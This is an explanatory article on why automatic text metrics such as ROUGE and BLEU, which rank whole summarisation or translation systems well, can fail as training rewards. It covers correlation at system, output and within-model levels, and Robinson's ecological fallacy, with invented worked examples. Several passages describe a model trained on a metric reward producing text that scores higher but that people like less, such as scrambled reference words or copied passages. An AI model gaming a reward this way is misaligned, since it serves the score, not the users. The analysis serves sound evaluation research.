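# Why a metric that ranks systems well can mislead as a training reward

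## Automatic metrics and their use as training rewards

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text. Some metrics rank summarisation programs in nearly the same order as human raters would. Engineers have also used these metrics as rewards, training a summariser to write whatever scores highest. A summariser trained this way can start to write summaries that human readers like less, even as its score rises.

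Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) reported in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that ROUGE, the most common metric for summaries, ranks whole summarisers reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents, but that its scores hardly separate the good summaries of a single document from the mediocre and bad ones.

A *system* is a complete text generator, such as one summarisation model, and an *output* is the text it produces for one input. A *reference* is a text that serves as an example of a good answer, usually written by a person. ROUGE and the older BLEU are *overlap metrics*, which count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference. They do not measure meaning, so a perfect synonym for a reference word gets no credit, the same as an unrelated word.

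### What ROUGE and BLEU count

Both metrics work with n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. A single word is a unigram and a pair of neighbouring words is a bigram. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of measures for summaries, the simplest of which is the share of the reference's n-grams that also turn up in the output:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \; \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g_n)}{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \; \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}(g_n)}$$

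The denominator is the number of n-grams in the references, and the numerator is the number of those that are matched in the output. A word that occurs twice in a reference counts as two matches only if the output also contains it twice. When there are several references, Lin scores the output against each one separately and keeps the highest score.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed length *n*. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of *m* words and an output of *n* words,

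$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

Here *R* is recall (how much of the reference the output covers), *P* is precision (how much of the output has support in the reference), and β sets the balance between them, with equal weight at β = 1. The evaluation campaigns for which Lin built the package set β so high that only recall counted. Adding words to an output can raise recall but never lower it, so many later papers report a balanced F-score for the whole ROUGE family, as Böhm and colleagues did.

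BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues proposed for machine translation in 2002, starts from precision instead. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula in compact form:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The term *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it appears in any one reference, so repeating "bridge" ten times does not raise the score. Usually *N* is 4 and the four weights *w<sub>n</sub>* are equal. Unlike recall, precision favors short outputs, since a two-word output can easily be perfect. The brevity penalty BP corrects for this by lowering the score when the output's length *c* is less than the length *r* of the reference closest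 in length.

Adding the logarithms of the four precisions is equivalent to multiplying the precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. This hardly matters over a complete test set, because Papineni and colleagues summed the counts over all sentences before dividing, and at least one four-word match nearly always exists. But a single short output very often has no four-word match, so Chang and colleagues, who needed a score for each output, had to add a smoothing correction to keep BLEU from being zero.

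### A worked example

An invented news sentence reads, "Riverton's council closed the Mill Street bridge to traffic on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports." The reference summary and two competing summaries are as follows:

- Reference: "the council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks"
- Output A: "officials shut the bridge because inspectors discovered damage"
- Output B: "the bridge found cracks after the council closed engineers"

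Output A is a sound paraphrase. Output B is nonsense made from the reference's own words.

The reference has nine words. Output A shares "the" (once, although the reference has it twice) and "bridge", so its ROUGE-1 is 2/9. Output B contains all nine words and scores 9/9. The reference has eight bigrams, of which A contains one, "the bridge", for a ROUGE-2 of 1/8. B contains four of them ("the bridge", "found cracks", "the council" and "council closed") and scores 4/8. The other measures come out the same way:

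| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L (recall only) | BLEU with N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the paraphrase | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| B, the scrambled text | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

With the usual *N* of 4 and no smoothing, BLEU gives both texts zero, since neither shares a four-word run with the reference.

More references help, but they may not change which summary scores higher. With a second reference close to the paraphrase, "officials shut the bridge after inspectors found damage", A's ROUGE-1 rises to 6/8 and its ROUGE-2 to 3/7, but B keeps its 1.00 and 0.50 from the first reference and stays ahead on both. In practice, Böhm and colleagues note, most large summarisation datasets have only one reference per document.

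The example is extreme, and a competent summariser would seldom write anything like B unprompted. But Lin's own paper already contains a smaller case of the same weakness. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one bigram with it, though they report opposite events. ROUGE-L separates them, at 0.75 and 0.50, but it also gives "the gunman police killed" 0.50, the same score as the sentence in which the gunman does the killing.

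### Human ratings and the models that predict them

To say that a metric errs, one needs a standard, and the standard is human judgement. Researchers collect it in two main ways.

The first is a rating scale. Böhm and colleagues used ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, gathered by Chaganty and colleagues in 2018. Five crowd workers scored each summary from −1 to 1 on a three-point scale for fluency, redundancy and overall quality, and Böhm and colleagues treated the average of the five overall scores as the true score. Translation researchers use finer scales. From 2017, annotators at WMT, the field's yearly conference and competition, scored each translated segment from 0 to 100, a method called *direct assessment*. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), protocols in which annotators mark errors have since replaced it. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation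 Metrics* (2022) describes one of these, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators list each error by type. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show annotators several translations of the same document together, have them mark major and minor errors, and then ask them to score each translation from 0% to 100%. On English-to-Japanese output from 12 models, this took less time and produced less noise than rating translations one by one.

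The second way is a paired comparison, in which a person sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such votes from its users. Each record contains an instruction, two answers from different models and the user's preference.

Human ratings are expensive, but a model, called a *learned metric*, can be trained to predict them. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that became widely used for translation. It is a multilingual language model trained further on human judgements to estimate the score a human would give, using the source sentence, the output and a reference. A variant works without the reference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a more recent metric, which is based on a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model and learned from both direct assessments and MQM error markings.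 Learned metrics can give credit for "shut" where the reference has "closed", but they also pick up accidental patterns in the ratings.

A *reward model* is likewise a model trained on human judgements, but its purpose is to supply the score that a learning system maximises. Böhm and colleagues trained theirs in two ways. One was to predict the ratings directly, by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual score. The other used only the order within pairs. If the model gives scores *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>* to two summaries of the same document, the probability it assigns to a human preferring the first is

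$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

Learned metrics and reward models are thus closely related. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two research communities have largely overlooked this. In his citation counts, fewer than 10% of the papers that either field cites come from the other. He also sees differences, since a metric usually measures one defined aspect of quality for one task, whereas a reward model for a chat assistant has to cover many tasks, as well as behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, on which organisations set their own policies.

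### How a score becomes a reward

A text generator assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. Reinforcement learning treats the model as this probability distribution, called the *policy*, and changes it by trial and error. The training procedure samples one or more outputs from the policy, scores them with a reward function, and makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Training requires only these scores, not examples of better text. If the two samples were outputs A and B from the example, a ROUGE reward would make B more likely.

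The idea of using overlap metrics as training rewards came from a practical problem described in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015). Text generators of the time learned to predict the next word of a reference text from the reference's own previous words. In use, they had to write a whole text, building on their own earlier words. An early mistake put the model in a position that had not occurred in training, which led to further mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues named this problem *exposure bias*.

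They also objected to the training objective. Training maximised the probability of each correct next word, but researchers then judged the finished model by BLEU or ROUGE. Ordinary training methods could not optimise these metrics directly. Those methods need to know how the score responds to a tiny change in the model's parameters, but a count of matching words stays flat until some word changes, and then it jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it needs only the score for a complete output. It also trains the model on its own output, which deals with exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues chose BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards because they would use these metrics at test time, and they remarked that any other metric would do as easily.

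However, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a policy that starts at random will almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore first trained the model to predict the next word. They then applied reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each sentence, and gradually extended it to earlier words until it covered the whole sentence. Starting from a model that can already write is still the normal practice.

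Others soon applied metric rewards to translation, image captioning and summarisation, as Gehrmann recounts. Learned metrics and then reward models later largely replaced overlap metrics, but some work still used them. In 2025, Chang and colleagues used BLEU as a reward for training chat models to follow instructions, with references written partly by other language models.

### What the metrics were for

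BLEU and ROUGE were designed to compare systems, not to train them. The U in both names stands for "understudy", because the metrics stand in for human judges. According to Lin's paper, even a simple large-scale manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a summarisation competition sponsored by NIST, the American standards institute, would have taken more than 3,000 hours of human work. Developers could not wait that long to find out whether this month's system was better than last month's.

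Lin tested ROUGE for the same use. For one task in the 2001 competition, human judges had scored 149 summaries from each of twelve systems for how much of a human-written summary's content they covered. Lin averaged each system's human scores and its ROUGE scores, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of twelve averages. He did the same for the other tasks and for the following two years. A summary that ROUGE scored far too high or too low could have little effect on the result, because it was one of 149 in its system's average. For single texts, he used the sentences about the police and the gunman to conclude that ROUGE-L "can work reliably at sentence level".

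## Agreement across systems and agreement on single outputs

Lin tested ROUGE by averaging each system's scores over all the documents, then correlating the ROUGE averages with the human averages. He could also have used the same scores to correlate ROUGE with the human scores across the twelve systems' summaries of each document, then averaged those correlations. The two procedures can give opposite results, because a metric can rank the systems in exactly the right order overall while reversing the order of their outputs on every document.

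### Three correlations from the same scores

Researchers who test a metric usually start with two tables, one of metric scores and one of human scores. Each table has a row for each of *N* systems and a column for each of *M* inputs, and each cell holds the score of the one output that the system produced for that input. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric score of system *i*'s output for input *j*, and $z_{ij}$ the human score of the same output. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, put *N* at a few to dozens and *M* at tens to thousands. One of their datasets, Chinese news translated into English, has 16 systems and 376 inputs.

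The usual measure of agreement between two lists of scores is Pearson's correlation:

$$\text{corr}(x,z) = \frac{\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})(z_k-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (z_k-\bar{z})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between two lists of scores is 1 if the paired scores, plotted as points, lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The two lists can use different scales, because stretching or shifting either of them does not change the result.

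*System-level agreement* averages each row and then correlates the *N* pairs of averages:

$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{corr}_i\left(\bar{x}_i, \bar{z}_i\right), \qquad \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}, \qquad \bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_{ij}$$

*Summary-level agreement* reverses the two steps. It correlates the *N* pairs of scores for each input, and then averages the *M* correlations:

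$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{corr}_i\left(x_{ij}, z_{ij}\right)$$

The *pooled correlation* ignores rows and columns and treats all *N* × *M* outputs as one long list:

$$r_{\text{pool}} = \text{corr}_{i,j}\left(x_{ij}, z_{ij}\right)$$

In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) give the system-level and summary-level formulas in this form. They add that an average of correlations is not strictly a correlation, although summarisation researchers routinely report such averages.

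*Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) describes system-level correlation as a test of how well a metric compares summarisers, and summary-level correlation as a test of whether it can reliably compare different systems' summaries of the same document. The summary-level formula never compares outputs for different inputs, so it is not affected by some articles being harder to summarise than others. The pooled correlation mixes easy and hard inputs, which can raise or lower it.

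### Three systems and two documents

The following invented scores for systems A, B and C show how far the results can diverge:

| System | Document 1, metric | Document 1, human | Document 2, metric | Document 2, human | Average, metric | Average, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The averages are 4, 5 and 6 on both measures, so the system-level correlation is 1. On document 1 the metric scores fall from A to C while the human scores rise, and on document 2 the metric scores rise while the human scores fall. The correlation is −1 on each document, so the summary-level correlation is also −1. The pooled correlation uses the deviations of all twelve scores from their common mean of 5. The products of the deviations sum to −12, and the squared deviations sum to 20 for each measure, so the pooled correlation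 is −12/20, or −0.6.

A developer could rely completely on this metric to choose which system to release, but if they used it to pick the best output for each document, they would pick the worst one both times.

The averages agree because each measure spreads its scores widely on a different document. On document 1, raters put C six points ahead of A, while the metric puts A two points ahead of C. On document 2, the metric puts C six points ahead, while raters put A two points ahead. Under each measure, C's six-point lead outweighs A's two-point lead, so C finishes two points ahead on average. The size of the spread affects these averages but not the correlation for a single document.

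This can happen with any number of documents. The sign of the system-level correlation is the sign of the covariance between the two sets of averages, and that covariance breaks down into one term for every possible pairing of documents:

$$\text{cov}_i\left(\bar{x}_i, \bar{z}_i\right) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \text{cov}_i\left(x_{ij}, z_{ik}\right)$$

Each term compares metric scores on document *j* with human scores on document *k*. Only the terms with *j* = *k* compare scores of the same text, and both are −2 in the example. Pairing metric scores on document 1 with human scores on document 2 gives 0.67, and the reverse pairing gives 6. The average of all four terms is 0.67, positive even though both same-document terms are negative.

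With 100 documents there are 10,000 terms, and only 100 of them compare scores of the same text. The other 99% depend on whether the systems that score well on one document also get good ratings on another. Measuring this makes sense when the aim is to find the better system, since a better system should be better on most documents. But it means that how well the metric scores individual texts has almost no effect on the result.

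### Counting pairs

Because correlations are hard to picture, researchers often report *pairwise accuracy* instead, which is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. In the example, the metric orders all three pairs of systems correctly, so its system-level accuracy is 100%. Each of the two documents also has three pairs of outputs, and the metric orders all six incorrectly, so its output-level accuracy is 0%.

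Kendall's τ is a correlation based on the same count. If *C* is the number of pairs that both measures order the same way and *D* the number that they order in opposite ways, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a τ of 0.5, and chance-level accuracy of 50% corresponds to a τ of 0.

Ties complicate the count for single outputs much more than for systems, whose averages are seldom exactly equal. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined human error markings from the WMT translation competition of 2022. For English to German, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human scores, mostly because annotators had found no error in either translation. None of the versions of Kendall's τ that WMT had used gave a metric credit for recognising such a tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed an accuracy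 that does:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

*T<sub>hm</sub>* counts the pairs that are tied on both measures, *T<sub>h</sub>* those tied only in the human scores, and *T<sub>m</sub>* those tied only in the metric scores. Many metrics give scores with several decimal places, so they almost never produce ties. To treat them fairly, the proposal includes a calibration procedure that introduces ties into their scores. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) reports that WMT made this accuracy official in 2023.

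Another problem is that the correlation is undefined when all outputs for an input get the same score, because its denominator is then zero. Researchers leave such inputs out of the average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag showed that this can raise a metric's correlation. They sorted the scores of Metric-X, one of the two best metrics in the 2022 competition, into a few equally wide bands. The summary-level correlation rose by a large margin, even though the banding discarded information. Translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to order, now often had equal scores, and inputs where every translation was tied dropped out of the calculation. Two summary-level correlations are therefore comparable only if they cover the same inputs.

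### Several outputs from one model

The usual tables hold one output per system and input. Even the summary-level correlation thus compares outputs of *different* systems. Reinforcement learning compares outputs of a single model, the policy, and in many set-ups it compares several outputs for the same input. The agreement that matters there is *within-model agreement*. To measure it, one has to sample *K* outputs from one model for each input and have people rate all of them. If $x_{jk}$ and $z_{jk}$ are the metric and human scores of sample *k* for input *j*, then

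$$r_{\text{within-model}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{corr}_k\left(x_{jk}, z_{jk}\right)$$

This is the summary-level formula with samples in place of systems, but it can give a very different value. Two systems may differ in their typical length, in how much they copy from the source, or in how often they write broken sentences. Samples from one model usually differ less in these ways, so a metric that relies on such broad differences has less information to distinguish them.

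Rearranging the usual tables does not yield this number. The closest alternative is to correlate each system's scores across inputs, then average over the systems. But that compares outputs for different inputs, so a metric can do well merely by giving high scores where the input was easy. In the two-document example, the correlation is −1 for both A and C. It is undefined for B, because both of B's scores are 5 on either measure.

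### Conflicting names

Names are not consistent across papers, so readers comparing results have to check the formula each time. "System-level" nearly always has the meaning given above, but the meanings of "summary-level", "sample-level" and "segment-level" vary between papers.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth use "summary-level" for the correlation computed separately for each input and then averaged. They mention that others had used the term for the pooled correlation. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) still uses it that way and calls the per-input average "sample-level". *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) also calls the per-input average "sample-level", but writes it as *r<sub>sum</sub>*.

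Translation researchers usually call agreement on single outputs "segment-level", because they divide texts into segments, often single sentences. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag list three calculations with this name: per input, pooled, and per system. WMT traditionally used the per-input version, switched to the pooled one in 2021, reported all three in 2022, and returned to the per-input version in 2023. *MetaMetrics* (2024) uses "segment-level" for a pooled correlation, and it describes a measure whose abbreviation begins with "seg" under the heading of system-level accuracy.

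| Source | Correlate per input, then average | Correlate all outputs at once | Correlate per system, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and colleagues, 2021 | summary-level | | |
| Deutsch and colleagues, 2023 | segment-level, group-by-item | segment-level, no-grouping | segment-level, group-by-system |
| Gao and colleagues | input level | global level | item level |
| *MetaMetrics* | | segment-level | |
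| Lawrence and colleagues | sample-level | summary-level | |
| Hossain and colleagues | sample-level | | |

The word "item" is especially confusing because two papers use it for opposite groupings. *Ties Matter* uses it to mean an input, so grouping by item means comparing the systems' outputs for one input. The "item level" of Gao and colleagues instead compares one system's outputs across all inputs.

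A measure can use the scores of single outputs and still be a system-level measure. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the example of soft pairwise accuracy, an official system-level measure at WMT in 2024 and 2025. It uses the score of every segment, but only to estimate how confidently two systems can be told apart. The paper argues that a measure's level should depend on its meaning and intended use.

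The choice of formula also affects which metric looks best. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 metrics on SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, using twelve measures that combined the four ways of grouping scores with three correlation coefficients. No two measures produced the same ranking, and rankings differed more between groupings than between coefficients. Across all their datasets, the pooled Pearson correlation gave the most stable rankings and separated the metrics most clearly, while system-level grouping did worst on both. These results support using the pooled version when human ratings are scarce, but the support is weaker when the aim is to find a training reward, because a measure may consistently rank metrics by the wrong ability, such as telling easy inputs from hard ones.

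### Why averaging lifts a weak metric

The two-document table was built to produce a reversal. A simpler and probably more common situation is a metric that can hardly judge single outputs at all but ranks systems very well. A small statistical model shows how this comes about. Let

$$z_{ij} = q_i + u_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} = q_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of system *i*, which both scores contain. The term *u<sub>ij</sub>* is how far people rate this output above or below the system's usual standard. It includes both real differences in quality between the system's outputs and the raters' inconsistency. The term *e<sub>ij</sub>* covers everything else that affects the metric score, such as a lucky choice of words. Suppose *q* has a variance of 1 across systems, *u* and *e* each have a variance of 9, and all three are independent. The metric score then carries no information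 about which of a system's outputs are its good ones.

Now average over *n* inputs. The system's quality stays in both averages, while the variance of the averaged *u* and *e* shrinks to 9/*n*. The covariance between the two averages is 1, the variance of each is 1 + 9/*n*, and so the correlation across systems is

$$r_{\text{sys}} = \frac{1}{1 + 9/n}$$

| Inputs averaged | Correlation across systems | Pairs of systems in the right order | Correlation within one system |
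|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 53% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 68% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 87% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 96% | 0 |

The column of percentages assumes that all three terms follow a normal distribution, and "right" means the order of the average human scores. Only the number of inputs changes between rows; the metric stays the same. With more inputs, the metric goes from nearly useless to nearly perfect at ranking systems, but it remains useless for choosing between two outputs of the same system.

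The first row also gives the expected summary-level correlation in this model, 0.10, because that calculation compares systems on one input at a time. This correlation comes entirely from differences between systems, so a positive value does not prove that a metric can rank samples from one system.

The correlation depends as much on how far apart the systems are as on the number of inputs. If the systems' quality has a variance of σ² instead of 1, the correlation becomes σ²/(σ² + 9/*n*). With σ² = 0.1, averaging over 100 inputs gives a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.92. Including some very poor systems in a test therefore makes a metric look better than it would in a comparison of similar systems, which is the comparison developers usually need. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimated that ROUGE's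 correlation with human judgement falls to nearly zero when the systems' ROUGE scores differ by as little as they commonly do in practice.

Averaging removes only errors that vary independently from one output to the next. If one system paraphrases while another copies phrases from the article, and the references also copy, an overlap metric will score the paraphrasing system too low on nearly every document, and adding documents will not correct this. In the model, such an error is an extra term *b<sub>i</sub>* that is added to the metric score and is the same for all of a system's outputs. If *b<sub>i</sub>* has a variance of 1 and is independent of quality, the correlation is 0.66 for 100 inputs and 0.70 for 1,000, and never exceeds 0.71, however large the test set.

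Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how much of a metric's error would persist however large the test set. They defined a system's true quality as the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of human judgements. They then repeatedly resampled existing data to estimate how often a metric picked the wrong system of a pair, and how much of that error came from the limited size of the test set. ROUGE picked the wrong summariser in 29.6% of 136 pairs, and 29.4 percentage points of this would have remained with an unlimited test set. For BLEU, on 1,324 pairs of translation systems, the error was 14.1%, of which 12.7 points would have remained. At the test sizes in use, then, most of the error was consistent and could not be removed by averaging over more outputs.

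The same analysis shows why metrics are useful for comparing systems. Wei and Jia assumed that human ratings are right on average, but the ratings vary a great deal from one judgement to the next. A metric's scores vary less, so it can be more reliable than a small human evaluation despite its consistent errors. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words, chose the better translation system about as reliably as an evaluation with 600 human judgements per system. Whether human ratings are right on average is open to question, since many of the raters were crowd workers, and Wei and Jia acknowledge that professional linguists score differently.

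A metric can also fail across systems and succeed within each one. For example, a metric could measure exactly how far each output is above or below its system's average quality, but add a constant to each system's scores that is unrelated to the system's quality. It would agree perfectly with raters when comparing samples from one model. But its averages over many inputs would order the systems at random, so it would fail a system-level test.

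### The ecological fallacy

Statisticians have known since the middle of the twentieth century that a correlation between group averages can differ from the correlation between individuals. The standard reference is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which the sociologist William S. Robinson published in 1950. Sociologists of the time often had figures only for areas, such as the percentage of illiterate residents in each state, and drew conclusions from them about people. Robinson called correlations between such area figures *ecological*, and used the United States census of 1930 to compare them with the correlations between individuals:

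| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The area figures greatly exaggerate a weak relation in the first row and reverse the direction of the relation in the second. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, but they had mostly settled in states where illiteracy was low among everyone else. Drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between groups later became known as the *ecological fallacy*.

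Systems correspond to the states in Robinson's study, and outputs correspond to the residents. Lin's correlation between twelve pairs of averages is an ecological correlation, and it is sound evidence about systems. Someone who chooses a training reward because of its high system-level correlation commits the ecological fallacy by treating that correlation as evidence about single outputs.

Robinson's paper also contains a formula that connects the levels. Rearranged, and with systems as the groups, it reads

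$$r_{\text{pool}} = \eta_x \eta_z \, r_{\text{sys}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_z^2}\; r_{\text{dev}}$$

η<sub>x</sub>² is the share of the variance in metric scores that lies between systems, and η<sub>z</sub>² is the same share for human scores. *r*<sub>dev</sub> is the correlation between metric and human scores after subtracting each system's average from its scores. In the two-document example, one fifth of the variance lies between systems on both measures and *r*<sub>dev</sub> is −1, so the formula gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, as before. In the averaging model, with a very large number of inputs, one tenth of the variance lies between systems, *r*<sub>sys</sub> is 1 and *r*<sub>dev</sub> is 0, so the pooled correlation is 0.1. The system-level correlation is perfect in both cases, but this does not limit *r*<sub>dev</sub>, which can take any value from −1 to 1.

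The ecological fallacy is easily confused with *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation holds within each of several groups but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Simpson's paradox involves the same individual data points before and after combining, whereas an ecological correlation replaces them with averages. The two-document example is not a case of Simpson's paradox, at least with documents as the groups, because the correlation is −1 on each document and still negative when the documents are pooled. It becomes positive only when the scores are averaged by system.

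A metric can correlate strongly with human scores across a pooled set of outputs even if it orders every pair of outputs for the same document wrongly. Suppose systems A, B and C get metric scores of 1, 2 and 3 on a hard document, and human scores of 3, 2 and 1. On an easy document, the metric scores are 7, 8 and 9, and the human scores are 9, 8 and 7. The correlation is −1 on each document. The system averages are 4, 5 and 6 for the metric and 6, 5 and 4 for the raters, so their correlation is also −1. Pooling all six outputs, however, gives a correlation of 0.86, because both measures are high on the easy document and low on the hard one. If a paper reported this as a "segment-level" result, it would look like strong evidence that the metric can judge single outputs.

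## How well metrics have agreed with human ratings at each level

According to *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a survey by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), the inventors of BLEU and ROUGE reported correlations with human judgement only for whole systems. Other researchers later tested these two metrics on single outputs. The inventors of some newer metrics, such as BERTScore and METEOR (an overlap metric that also credits synonyms), tested both levels themselves.

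### Both levels on the same sentences

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) compared 21 metrics with the median human ratings of 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels. Three text generators wrote the sentences from structured facts, such as a name, an area and a price range. Three crowd workers rated each sentence on six-point scales for informativeness, naturalness and quality.

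They first correlated metric scores with human ratings across each system's sentences, separately for each of three datasets. The highest positive correlation was 0.33, between informativeness and sentence length in words, for one system on one dataset. The best overlap metric on the same sentences was a version of BLEU that counts only single words, at 0.30. For another system's sentences about hotels, no overlap metric correlated above 0.10 with any of the three ratings.

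These correlations compare sentences written for different inputs. Novikova and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a learner needs. They checked whether a metric ordered two systems' sentences for the same input as the raters did, with ties allowed. The metrics agreed with the raters in 30.6% to 49.8% of cases, depending on the metric, the dataset and the rating, while random scores agreed in 25.4% to 44.5%. Most metrics did not do significantly better than random. Part of the problem was that raters often gave both sentences the same score and the metrics almost never did. When Novikova and colleagues rounded the metric scores to the raters' scale on the dataset with the worst results, all the word-based metrics beat random scores at predicting informativeness.

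They concluded that metrics are nevertheless reliable at the system level, but they had little evidence for this. Each of the three datasets contained sentences from only two systems, so there were only three comparisons. The system with more word overlap was rated more informative in all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. It was rated more natural in two and higher in quality in one, and several of these differences were too small to be statistically significant.

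*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also reported low correlations for single sentences and argued that the choice of level strongly affects the result of such a study.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the raters

Human ratings contain random error, which lowers any correlation with them. If a share ρ of the variance in the ratings reflects real differences between outputs, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho}$$

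Novikova and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.45 between their crowd workers. Even if we pessimistically treat 0.45 as the reliability of the three workers' combined score, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.67. Correcting the best observed correlation for rater error would raise it from 0.33 to 0.49, so rater error explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

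*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues in which inconsistent annotation hardly affected the ranking of systems but made the ranking of single summaries unstable. Ratings also depend on who gives them. *SummEval* prints three summaries of one news story to which experts gave average coherence scores of 5.0, 2.7 and 3.3. The crowd workers' averages were 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0, so they hardly distinguished them.

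Metrics also agree with human ratings more closely on bad outputs than on good ones. Novikova and colleagues found that word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with human ratings for sentences rated low on informativeness, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good sentences. Low ratings made up at most 7% of the data, while 79% of the sentences had good ratings for informativeness. A metric like this can detect broken sentences but is little help in choosing between two acceptable ones.

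### ROUGE on SummEval

SummEval, the dataset that Fabbri and colleagues built, became the standard test for summary metrics. Experts rated summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency with the article's facts, fluency and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues give the number of systems as 16, but Wei and Jia count 17 in the same data, and the published coefficients fit 17. The overlap metrics and BERTScore had 11 references per article to work with. The table gives the system-level agreement as Kendall's τ:

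| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore (F-score) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Copying density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A τ of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 ranks about 71% of system pairs correctly for relevance. ROUGE-L ranks only 54% correctly for coherence, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

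The last two rows are simple statistics that ignore the references. Copying density is the average length of the copied passage that each word of a summary belongs to. It ranks the systems by consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 does, probably because a system that copies long passages seldom gets the facts wrong. It is therefore a fair way to compare these systems, but a model trained to maximise it would learn to copy.

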